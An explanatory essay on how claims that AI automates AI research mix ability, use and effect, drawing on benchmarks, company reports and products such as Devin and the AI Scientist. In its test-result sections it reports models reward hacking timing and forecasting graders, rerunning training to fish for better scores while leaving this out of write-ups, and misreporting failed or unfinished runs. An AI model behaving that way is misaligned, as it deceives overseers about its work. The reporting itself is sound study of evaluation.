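# Claims That AI Is Automating AI Research: Ability, Use and Effect

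## Three claims made in the same words

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing and improving AI systems, from choosing research questions to running experiments and reporting results. People did nearly all of this work until a few years ago. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hand parts of it to those systems and plan to hand over more. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

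Much of the interest in the subject comes from a possible feedback loop. If AI systems can improve AI systems, each generation could help build the next, and capabilities could advance faster than people can study or oversee them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that AI had not reached that point but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Governments that set reporting rules for AI companies, and companies that decide how much human review to keep, therefore have good reason to ask how far the automation has gone.

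Public statements about whether AI is automating AI research mix three kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is about what an AI system could do under stated conditions. An *adoption claim* is about how much people use AI in real work, and for what. An *impact claim* is about what AI changes, compared with what would have happened without it. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction by proposing separate metrics for AI systems' potential to do R&D, automation in practice, and AI progress.

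### One sentence, three readings

"AI writes most of our code" can express any of the three claims, partly because the English simple present tense describes both what a thing can do and what it regularly does. "This car does 130 miles an hour" can be true of a car that has never been driven, whereas "Anna drives to work" is false if she only has a licence.

As a capability claim, the sentence means that an AI system, if given the tasks that the company's code has to perform, would produce working code for most of them. The evidence comes from tests such as SWE-bench, in which a model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must produce a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. How much instruction the system gets, which tools it has and how many attempts it may make are all part of the claim. In this sense, the sentence could be true of a company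 that forbids its staff to use AI.

As an adoption claim, it means that over some period more than half of some body of code came from AI. The evidence is a count, and readers need to know which code and which period it covers. For example, Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude authored more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. That figure doesn't measure how hard the code was to write or whether anyone finished sooner.

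As an impact claim, the sentence means that the company gets more done because AI writes the code. That requires a comparison with what the same engineers would have done in the same months without AI, which nobody observed. Some AI-written code replaces code that people would have typed, and some would not have been written without AI, like the exploratory tools and long-deferred clean-up work that Anthropic describes among its own staff. Both kinds raise AI's share of the code, but they differ in what they add to what the company gets done. The hours that engineers save on typing may also go into instructing the system and checking its work.

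In a conversation about how fast AI is advancing, a listener will tend to hear the impact claim, whatever the speaker counted.

### The parts of AI research that are not code

Even an accurate impact claim about code covers only part of AI R&D. The research group Epoch AI has tried to list the whole. Its model was O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by the tasks they involve, and which economists use to track automation. The nearest O\*NET entry to an AI researcher's job has tasks as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho propose a much finer list of more than sixty tasks, in six phases:

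1. Decide: choosing what to work on.
2. Design: planning how to do it, for instance what an experiment should compare.
3. Build: making the code, data and infrastructure that the plan needs.
4. Run: carrying out training runs and tests, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping deployed systems working for users.
5. Analyze: working out what the results mean.
6. Communicate: telling others.

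Writing code belongs mostly to the building phase. A researcher who judges whether a training recipe deserves a larger trial, or who notices that an expensive run is going wrong, may write no code. Coding is also only part of the work in Anthropic's coarser division between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, working out what to try next). The company reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose.

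Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mainly cover software engineering and deal much less with generating and prioritizing research ideas. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Code is easy to measure because repositories record every change.

The task list has its own weakness, which Epoch AI acknowledges. It describes how people do AI research now, but future AI systems might make progress in entirely different ways. For example, they might not need to write each other memos. A count of automated human tasks would then understate how far automation had gone.

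### The chain from ability to progress

Most public claims that AI is speeding up AI research rely on a chain of five steps: AI systems have some ability, staff use it, the staff produce more, researchers become more productive, and AI progress (the rate at which AI systems improve) increases. Moving from one step to the next requires a *linking assumption*, a premise that speakers usually leave out.

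| Step | Linking assumption |
|---|---|
| From ability to use | The test resembles the real work, and staff have the permission, the tools and enough trust to hand that work over. |
| From use to more output | AI saves more time than people spend instructing and correcting it, and they put the saved time into producing more. |
| From more output to more productive researchers | The extra output is worth having, and a shortage of it was holding research back. |
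| From more productive researchers to faster AI progress | Researchers' labor sets the pace, rather than computing power or something else. |

Capability claims belong at the start of the chain and adoption claims at the next step. Companies often publish figures from the middle of the chain, such as lines of code or experiments completed. These figures count what people and machines produced, but they do not show how valuable that output was or what caused it.

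All four assumptions may be true. Chan and colleagues find at least some speed-up plausible, even though they say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could slow progress. But if each assumption independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). An assumption may also hold only in part, in which case a large gain at one step produces a smaller gain at the next.

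Studies of the wider economy show the gap between ability and use. For each group of occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) compared the share of tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast with the share that people were doing with Claude. For computing and mathematical jobs, the figures were 94 percent and 33 percent. The comparison somewhat understates use, since it covers one company's models and gives only half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person. The ability ratings also date from 2023. Still, Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap partly to legal limits, the need for particular software and steps at which a person must check the result, none of which concern what the models can do. For example, the ratings class authorizing a drug refill as fully within a language model's reach, but the two researchers had not seen Claude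 do it. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) supports the same conclusion by another method. It tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, on a set of work scenarios and found that adoption rates were lower than the share of scenarios the agents completed correctly.

Firms also commonly use AI without much effect, at least by executives' accounts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) reports that 69 percent of firms actively use AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years. "Use" can mean little here, since the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. Their answers are also impressions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

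Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. For AI agents, Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The link failed only in part here, which is probably more typical than a complete failure.

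Using AI can even do harm. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which, on tasks beyond AI's abilities, workers with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than workers without it. The paper lists factors that decide the outcome, and most concern people and organizations: who the workers are, their existing skills, how long they take to learn the tools, their incentives, and how flexible their objectives are.

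Judging effect from ability can also lead to underestimates, because a narrow ability sometimes has a large effect. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose programs, runs and scores them automatically, and develops the most promising ones further. It therefore works only where a computer can score the answer, which excludes a good deal of research. Yet Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found continuously recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one component of the software behind Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A year later, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips.

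Gains of around one percent do not transform the pace of AI research, but they are large for a system that can do as few of a researcher's tasks as AlphaEvolve can. They come from the scale of what it altered, because a small saving across a worldwide fleet of computers frees a great deal of computing. The gains could not have been predicted from a list of the tasks AlphaEvolve can perform or a log of how many staff use it.

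### Slippage

*Slippage* means using evidence for one of the three kinds of claim to assert another, without stating the assumption that links them. It is a form of equivocation, which people usually describe as the fallacy of changing a word's meaning partway through an argument. The philosopher Tom Stoneham gives a more useful account in *On Equivocation* (2003). He considers this argument: bats are mammals; bats have handles; so some mammals have handles. If "bat" keeps one meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but the speaker has no reason to believe one of the premises: that bats have handles, if "bat" means the animal, or that bats are mammals, if it means the sporting equipment.

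On this view, a speaker can equivocate in a single sentence, by intending an ambiguous expression in one sense while having reasons that support it only in another. For example, a manager might say "AI writes most of our code", mean that AI has made the company much faster, and offer a count of merged lines when asked for evidence. The count may be correct, and the company may well be much faster, since Stoneham allows that an equivocator can put forward a sound argument. But the manager has no reason to offer anyone else for believing that the company is faster. The manager may not be trying to mislead anyone. Stoneham points out that in subtle cases the two meanings can be told apart only by examining the reasons, and until someone does, the speaker may not notice that there are two.

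Anthropic's June 2026 report opens with a mild case of using an output figure to support a claim about impact. The company states that AI is already accelerating the development of AI systems, but its only example there is the amount of code its engineers ship. Later in the report, Anthropic fills much of this gap by warning that lines of code overstate the productivity gain and by citing a staff survey and other internal evidence that a substantial gain remains. A journalist who quotes only the opening repeats the slip and omits the argument that readers could accept or dispute. After describing models' steep gains on public benchmarks, Anthropic also writes that benchmarks "can't reveal the impact" of AI on the speed of AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies.

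A speaker can legitimately argue from one kind of claim to another by stating and supporting the assumption that links them. Stoneham's defence against a charge of equivocation is to give reasons for each premise under a single reading, and it works here too. Suppose a system fixes most of the bugs in a test. A company can then argue that the system saves labor if it can show from its logs that engineers give the system the same kind of bugs, and from a trial with and without the system that they finish sooner with it. The argument might still be wrong, but a critic could tell which assumptions to check.

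The same requirement applies to sceptics. Those who conclude from small measured effects that AI systems can do little of the work are assuming that capable systems would already have produced large effects. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because Massenkoff and McCrory found unused abilities, and Chen and Stratton found slower code reviews in the firms they studied.

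## Test results taken as evidence about research work

Before a capability test begins, its designer must set the goal, the scoring rule, the tools the AI system may use, and the time or money it may spend. CORE-Bench, a typical example, tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. The system receives the code and data behind a paper and must rerun the code and confirm the paper's results, so the correct answers exist before it starts. Anthropic reports that success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

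The choice of tools alone can greatly change a score. One of Anthropic's tests asks for faster versions of a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard scaffold, less than the older model achieved with the experimental one.

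A test supplies a clear goal and a way to score the result, which researchers often have to work out for themselves. Epoch AI contrasts a typical benchmark task, adapting a small language model, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success. An open question has no answer key, so the researcher also has to judge whether a result is real and when to give up. Some research work does come with a clear goal and score, such as making a program faster without changing its output, and a test of that work can closely resemble the job. Anthropic's June 2026 report includes one test of that kind and two that leave more of the judgment to the model.

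### Making training code faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed. By April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the starting speed.

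Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup in the test does not mean AI now makes AI training 52 times faster, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Companies have strong reasons to remove waste from the code that trains their largest models, so that code leaves much less room. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It is a different system and worked on a different problem, but its result gives some idea of how much a test multiple and a production gain can differ.

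Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of the training code does not mean it is thirteen times as good as a person who reaches 4-fold, because speed-up may not be proportional to the work required. In the kernel test, Anthropic treats a 4-fold speed-up as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200-fold as eight hours and 300-fold as forty hours. Going from 200-fold to 300-fold therefore takes four times as long as reaching 200-fold. For the training code, Anthropic gives only the 4-fold reference point, so the 52-fold result cannot be converted into human hours. The training-code test does show that Mythos Preview went far beyond what a skilled person achieves in a working day on this task. It also allows a fair comparison with Opus 4.5, which reached about 17-fold under the same conditions, and Opus 4.6, which reached 34-fold.

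Another weakness of automatic scoring is that a program checks only what its designer thought to check. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview doing this in two ways it had not seen before in these tests. In the training-code test, the clock ran only during one function call. The model moved the real computation into a function that ran outside that call, so the timed part only had to look up a finished answer. In a forecasting test, the model found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data.

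Anthropic checked the transcripts of all trials, excluded the flawed ones from the final scores, and had people review every trial with a top score. The figure of 52 therefore leaves out the hacks that Anthropic found, but it depends on that checking as much as on the automatic score. An engineer who received such a "speed-up" at work would have to check it too.

Anthropic originally used these tests to identify models that could not speed up research substantially, since a model that failed them probably lacked abilities it would need. Passing them does not show that a model can speed up research that much, because research also requires other abilities. Recent models pass nearly all of the tests, so Anthropic says they no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of the company's threshold for automated R&D. When Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its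 researchers, it relied mainly on daily use of the model instead.

Daily use had exposed kinds of mistakes that the tests don't cover. In one session, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had misread the target amount of training as the amount completed. It checked again only after the user doubted the report. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment when the model does so well on any task defined and checkable enough to become a formal test.

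### Choosing the next step

The second result in Anthropic's report concerns judgment. Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

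Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human's decision left room for improvement, so this result does not show that AI makes better research decisions than humans. Anthropic says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of model and human judgment. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

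The two figures together allow a rough calculation. Suppose that researchers take a poor step in a share *p* of their decisions and a strong one in the rest. If a model wins 64 percent of the comparisons in the first group and 20 percent in the second, its overall win rate is

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*).

This exceeds one half only if *p* is greater than about 0.68, so the model would usually choose better than the researchers only if they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The calculation simplifies a lot, since many real decisions are neither clearly poor nor clearly strong, and a count of wins doesn't reflect how much each decision matters.

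Anthropic ran the second set to check whether its judge, a Claude model, favored suggestions from Claude models. The low win rate on that set makes it unlikely that the judge favors them regardless of quality, although a smaller bias could remain. The 64 percent figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

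This ability is also hard to use in practice. Anthropic found the 129 moments by looking back at sessions whose outcome it knew. A researcher doesn't know during a session which decisions will turn out to be detours, and always following the model's advice would mean giving up many good moves too. A trial in which researchers saw the suggestions as they worked, and could accept or reject them, would come much closer to measuring an effect.

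### Running a project from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents took on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they managed to close:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

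The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

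This is stronger evidence about research ability than the speed test because the agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The two percentages don't compare people and agents hour for hour. If both researchers worked a forty-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. That matters less to a company that wants the problem solved, since the computing cost only about $22 per agent-hour.

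The more serious limit is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The purpose of such research is to find a method that works on the models people use, which the score did not measure. Scoring also required correct answers, which may be unavailable in the situations where people would most want a weak supervisor to work. The agents therefore did very well on the problem as scored, but the value of their solution outside the experiment remained doubtful.

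A test by Epoch AI gave a much less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that run AI training. Without internet access, the models had to invent a technique for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of that technique's gains on a generous count, and 15 percent once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and excluded gains outside the task. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

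Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and the transcripts show that they recognized the effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Staff therefore had to check everything by hand.

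The 97 percent and 15 percent figures differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week. Epoch AI compared its models with a published success, and most attempts by human researchers to invent a technique don't lead to one. The 15 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how far the models fall below a typical researcher, and quoting it as if it did is the same kind of mistake as quoting the 97 percent figure alone.

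Epoch AI also found that newer models failed to match the paper's results even though their training data probably included it. This is harder to explain by the choice of comparison. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. Their conclusion is in some tension with Anthropic's high opinion of Claude's skill at executing well-specified experiments. Both may be right if someone who knows a paper's idea still has many practical decisions to make, as is common in machine learning.

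### Grading models by the standard for staff

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

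*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the share of Epoch AI's requirements that each model's work met. Epoch AI would apply the same requirements to a person's work, and would be willing to hand the task over to a model that scored 100 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent each. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and an employee who handed in the same work would have had to revise it.

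One failure shows why a person had to grade the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that checked whether the experiment had run and whether the report contained a finding could have passed this work.

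*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, the sort of bias Anthropic had worried about in its judge.

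GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had tied on the tasks, while the index put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead. Someone who used the index to choose a model for this work in November would have missed a large difference.

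Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, rather than with people. They favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. The October results fit this explanation, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

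Epoch AI's trial is limited to a small number of tasks at one organization, which studies AI and does not train frontier models. The models also get a single attempt without help, which is harsher than most office work, where a colleague can return a draft with comments. Models that fail this trial could still save people time, so the scores don't support the claim that AI is of little use in research.

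### From a score to hours saved

A test with fixed conditions is good evidence that a system can do certain well-specified, checkable work, and that one model does it better than another. Conclusions about use also require knowing how often research involves such tasks and whether people give them to AI. Epoch AI can supply both facts for one small task, making basic charts. It dropped this task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate it.

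To judge AI's effect on research, we need to know how much time people spend instructing it and checking its work. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing it and checking the result take *c* hours. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so the AI saves time on average only if *c* is less than *pH*.

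The evaluation group METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. Anthropic gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours. Handing over a 12-hour task would then save time on average only if instructing the model and checking its work took less than six hours. This may take minutes for code with good automatic checks, but carefully checking a claimed research finding could mean repeating much of the analysis, as Epoch AI's staff found when they reviewed inflated results. Models with the same success rate can therefore save a lot of time in one part of research and none in another.

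The formula understates AI's benefit when a failed attempt still leaves a useful draft, and overstates it when the person misses an error and builds on it. It also covers only tasks that someone would have done anyway. Even so, it helps identify which measurements are missing. Anthropic's June report does not give, for any of its three results, the time people spent setting up the task and checking the output.

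## Products named after jobs: AI engineers, AI scientists and research interns

Several companies have given AI systems job titles, such as "AI software engineer", "AI Scientist" and "automated research intern". Machines have long shared names with jobs. A dishwasher can be an appliance or a person in a restaurant kitchen, and people know that the appliance doesn't scrape the plates or put them away. The limits of an AI system are harder to see, so people tend to assume from the title that it can do the whole job.

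The reasoning behind a title is often that a system is an engineer because it fixes bugs, as engineers do. This argument is invalid without the further assumption that a system which can do the tested tasks can also do the rest of the job. Employers make the same assumption when they hire people. Someone who does well in a hard programming interview can almost certainly remember last week's meeting, and will probably ask when an instruction makes no sense. Interviewers don't test these abilities because people with the tested skills nearly always have them, but AI systems with those skills may not.

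A large part of a research or engineering job is untested. People in these jobs choose what to work on, turn vague requests ("find out why the new model is worse at arithmetic") into specific tasks, and check the results before colleagues rely on them. They are also accountable for their work. They may have to explain a decision months later or repair the damage if it was wrong, and in a bad case they may lose their job.

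A title also blurs the kind of claim: "We have an AI engineer" can be about ability, use or effect.

### Devin

Cognition, an American start-up, presented Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Its main evidence came from SWE-bench, the test built from real bug reports. Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.9 percent, without help. The best earlier system had solved 2.0 percent without help, and 4.8 percent when told which files to edit. Devin was a large advance on a reasonable test, though it left most of the problems unsolved.

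Cognition also released videos, including one of Devin doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the client's request. The client wanted instructions for running a computer-vision model on a cloud server, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written.

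In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research lab, described a month of using Devin. Of the 20 tasks they gave it, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. They could not predict which tasks would work, even when a task resembled one that Devin had already done. They once asked for a deployment that the hosting service did not support. Devin kept trying for more than a day and invented features that the service didn't have, whereas a junior engineer would probably have reported the same day that it couldn't be done.

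Three successes in 20 is 15 percent, close to the product's benchmark score at launch. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and the sample was small, but buyers could still learn more about the product from that score than from its job title.

Cognition gave a more specific description of Devin in a November 2025 "performance review". It reported that users were merging 67 percent of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34 percent a year earlier. It said Devin was best suited to tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and did worse when the requirements were ambiguous or changed partway through.

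Devin is still in use in 2026 and competes with many other coding agents. Coding agents have improved greatly, so Answer.AI's count is a poor guide to what Devin can do today. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist in August 2024 as a system for fully automated scientific discovery. It started from working code that people had prepared for a small machine-learning experiment. A language model proposed variations, searched the literature to see whether they were new, changed the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. A language model then reviewed the paper as a conference referee would. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper and reported that its automated reviewer rated some papers above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference.

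Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested the system independently and published their findings in February 2025. Coding errors caused 42 percent of the experiments to fail. The literature search classed well-known techniques as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. The papers had a median of five citations, mostly to old work. Some contained invented numbers, and some had placeholder text instead of conclusions. Beel and his colleagues compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper, but they still called the system a leap forward because a complete paper cost only $6 to $15 and required about three and a half hours of human involvement.

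An author would catch most of these faults by reading the paper before submitting it. The AI Scientist could carry out each stage of research in some form, but it did not reliably detect when a stage had gone wrong.

Its successor produced better evidence. In 2025 Sakana chose three of the new version's papers and, with the organizers' consent, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Human referees gave one an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company noted that workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. *Nature* published a paper on the system in March 2026.

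Human referees are a better check than a program supplied by the system's developer. The result still supports the modest claim that the system could write a paper that passes workshop review, in one of three attempts, after people had picked the best candidates. Papers are the easiest part of a scientist's work to count, but an employer also wants findings that are true and worth building on, which workshop reviewers check only lightly.

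### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached the first goal, though it now called the assistant an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

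Part of OpenAI's standard was already public in March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days.

Gear Live (2026) picks out three qualifiers in the definition. "Well-defined" leaves out the work of turning a vague problem into a precise one. "Under human direction" lets a person choose the task and correct the system any number of times. "A few days" is short compared with most research projects. OpenAI also attached no success rate to the word "can", so a system that completed one such task in ten would arguably qualify.

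Even so, "intern" fits this definition better than "engineer" fitted Devin in 2024. Human interns also get defined tasks and a lot of direction. Unlike the AI, they learn over a summer and may return as researchers, which is largely why companies hire them. Gear Live adds that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The result may still be right, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading.

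Claims about interns also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In July 2026, The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The headline attributed a stronger claim to him, that the model was better at AI research than most human interns. A model could be the better choice for 80 percent of interns' tasks but unable to replace any intern, if every internship includes some of the other 20 percent.

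OpenAI's September report offers several kinds of evidence, which bear on its claim in different ways:

| Published evidence | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day; agents run for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Adoption | How much of the work was useful |
| Experiments per active experimenter are at a record high | Output | Whether the extra experiments were worth running, and whether AI or added computing power made them possible |
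| Agents succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them | Capability in use | How far success depends on the choice of tasks and on human help |
| Researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often | A hint of impact | Whether agents caused the drop |

The spending figures use API prices, the prices outside customers pay. In mid-August, researchers at the 90th percentile of use used more than $7,000 a day. By October the median had reached $2,400, four times the August median, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). However, switching to a more expensive model would raise the total even if the agents did the same work.

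Counts of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, have a similar problem. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These figures show that employees used AI much more, but not that the researcher did 50 times as much research.

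### Why agent-workdays are not labor replaced

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent. OpenAI adds up the running time of its research organization's agents, many of which run simultaneously, and compares the total with the hours people work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that the mid-August ratio of 3.1 comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. A researcher can reach that total by running four agents for a little over six hours each. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

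OpenAI's wording makes the number easy to misread. It writes of agent-workdays "of effort" for every workday of human labor, as if the two differed only in amount. It used the phrase again in a post for customers, *The work now within reach*. In the headline of *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, Free Press Journal called the running time "work hours" and compared it with the work hours of human researchers. Jungco warns against reading the figure as a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. OpenAI's follow-up of November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), correctly lists agent usage under "inputs".

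To get from running time to labor saved, one would need several more numbers. For each human workday, let *R* be the hours that agents run, and *s* the share of that time that leads to usable work. Let *k* be the hours a person would need to do what an agent does in one productive hour, and *d* the share of the usable work that people would otherwise have done themselves. If people spend *c* hours instructing the agents and checking their work, then

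hours saved = *R* × *s* × *k* × *d* − *c*.

Suppose half the running time leads to usable work, people would have done half of that work anyway, and instructing and checking take two hours. With *R* at 24.8, the researcher saves 6.2*k* − 2 hours a day, where *k* is the agents' speed relative to a human's. At a quarter of human speed, the researcher loses about half an hour a day. At human speed the saving is 4.2 hours, and at four times human speed it is 22.8 hours. All three cases would count as 3.1 agent-workdays.

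The value of *k* varies widely with the task. It is low if an agent's running time includes a night spent waiting for a training run to finish, and very high if the agent writes in ten minutes a program that would take a person all day. Running time can therefore overstate or understate the labor saved. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would halve the number of agent-workdays, though its users would be no worse off. OpenAI has published *R*. Its success rates give a rough idea of *s*, but they count tasks instead of hours. The other three quantities are missing.

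### Success with and without help

The success rates come closest to testing OpenAI's definition. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each delegated task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention, so the agents' unaided success rate on these tasks must have been below 50 percent. The Rundown AI gives later figures for success without help. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, and on tasks of two to four hours it rose from 23 percent to 46 percent.

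The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, since the definition allows for human direction, but they are evidence against the idea that the agents had taken over a job. To intervene, a person has to follow the work closely enough to see it going wrong. The number of interventions also doesn't show whether each one was a one-line correction or an hour of fixing problems.

Task length is more of a problem for the claim. Eight hours is one working day, but OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a few days. The unaided success rate is already lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, so it is probably lower still on the longest tasks in the definition.

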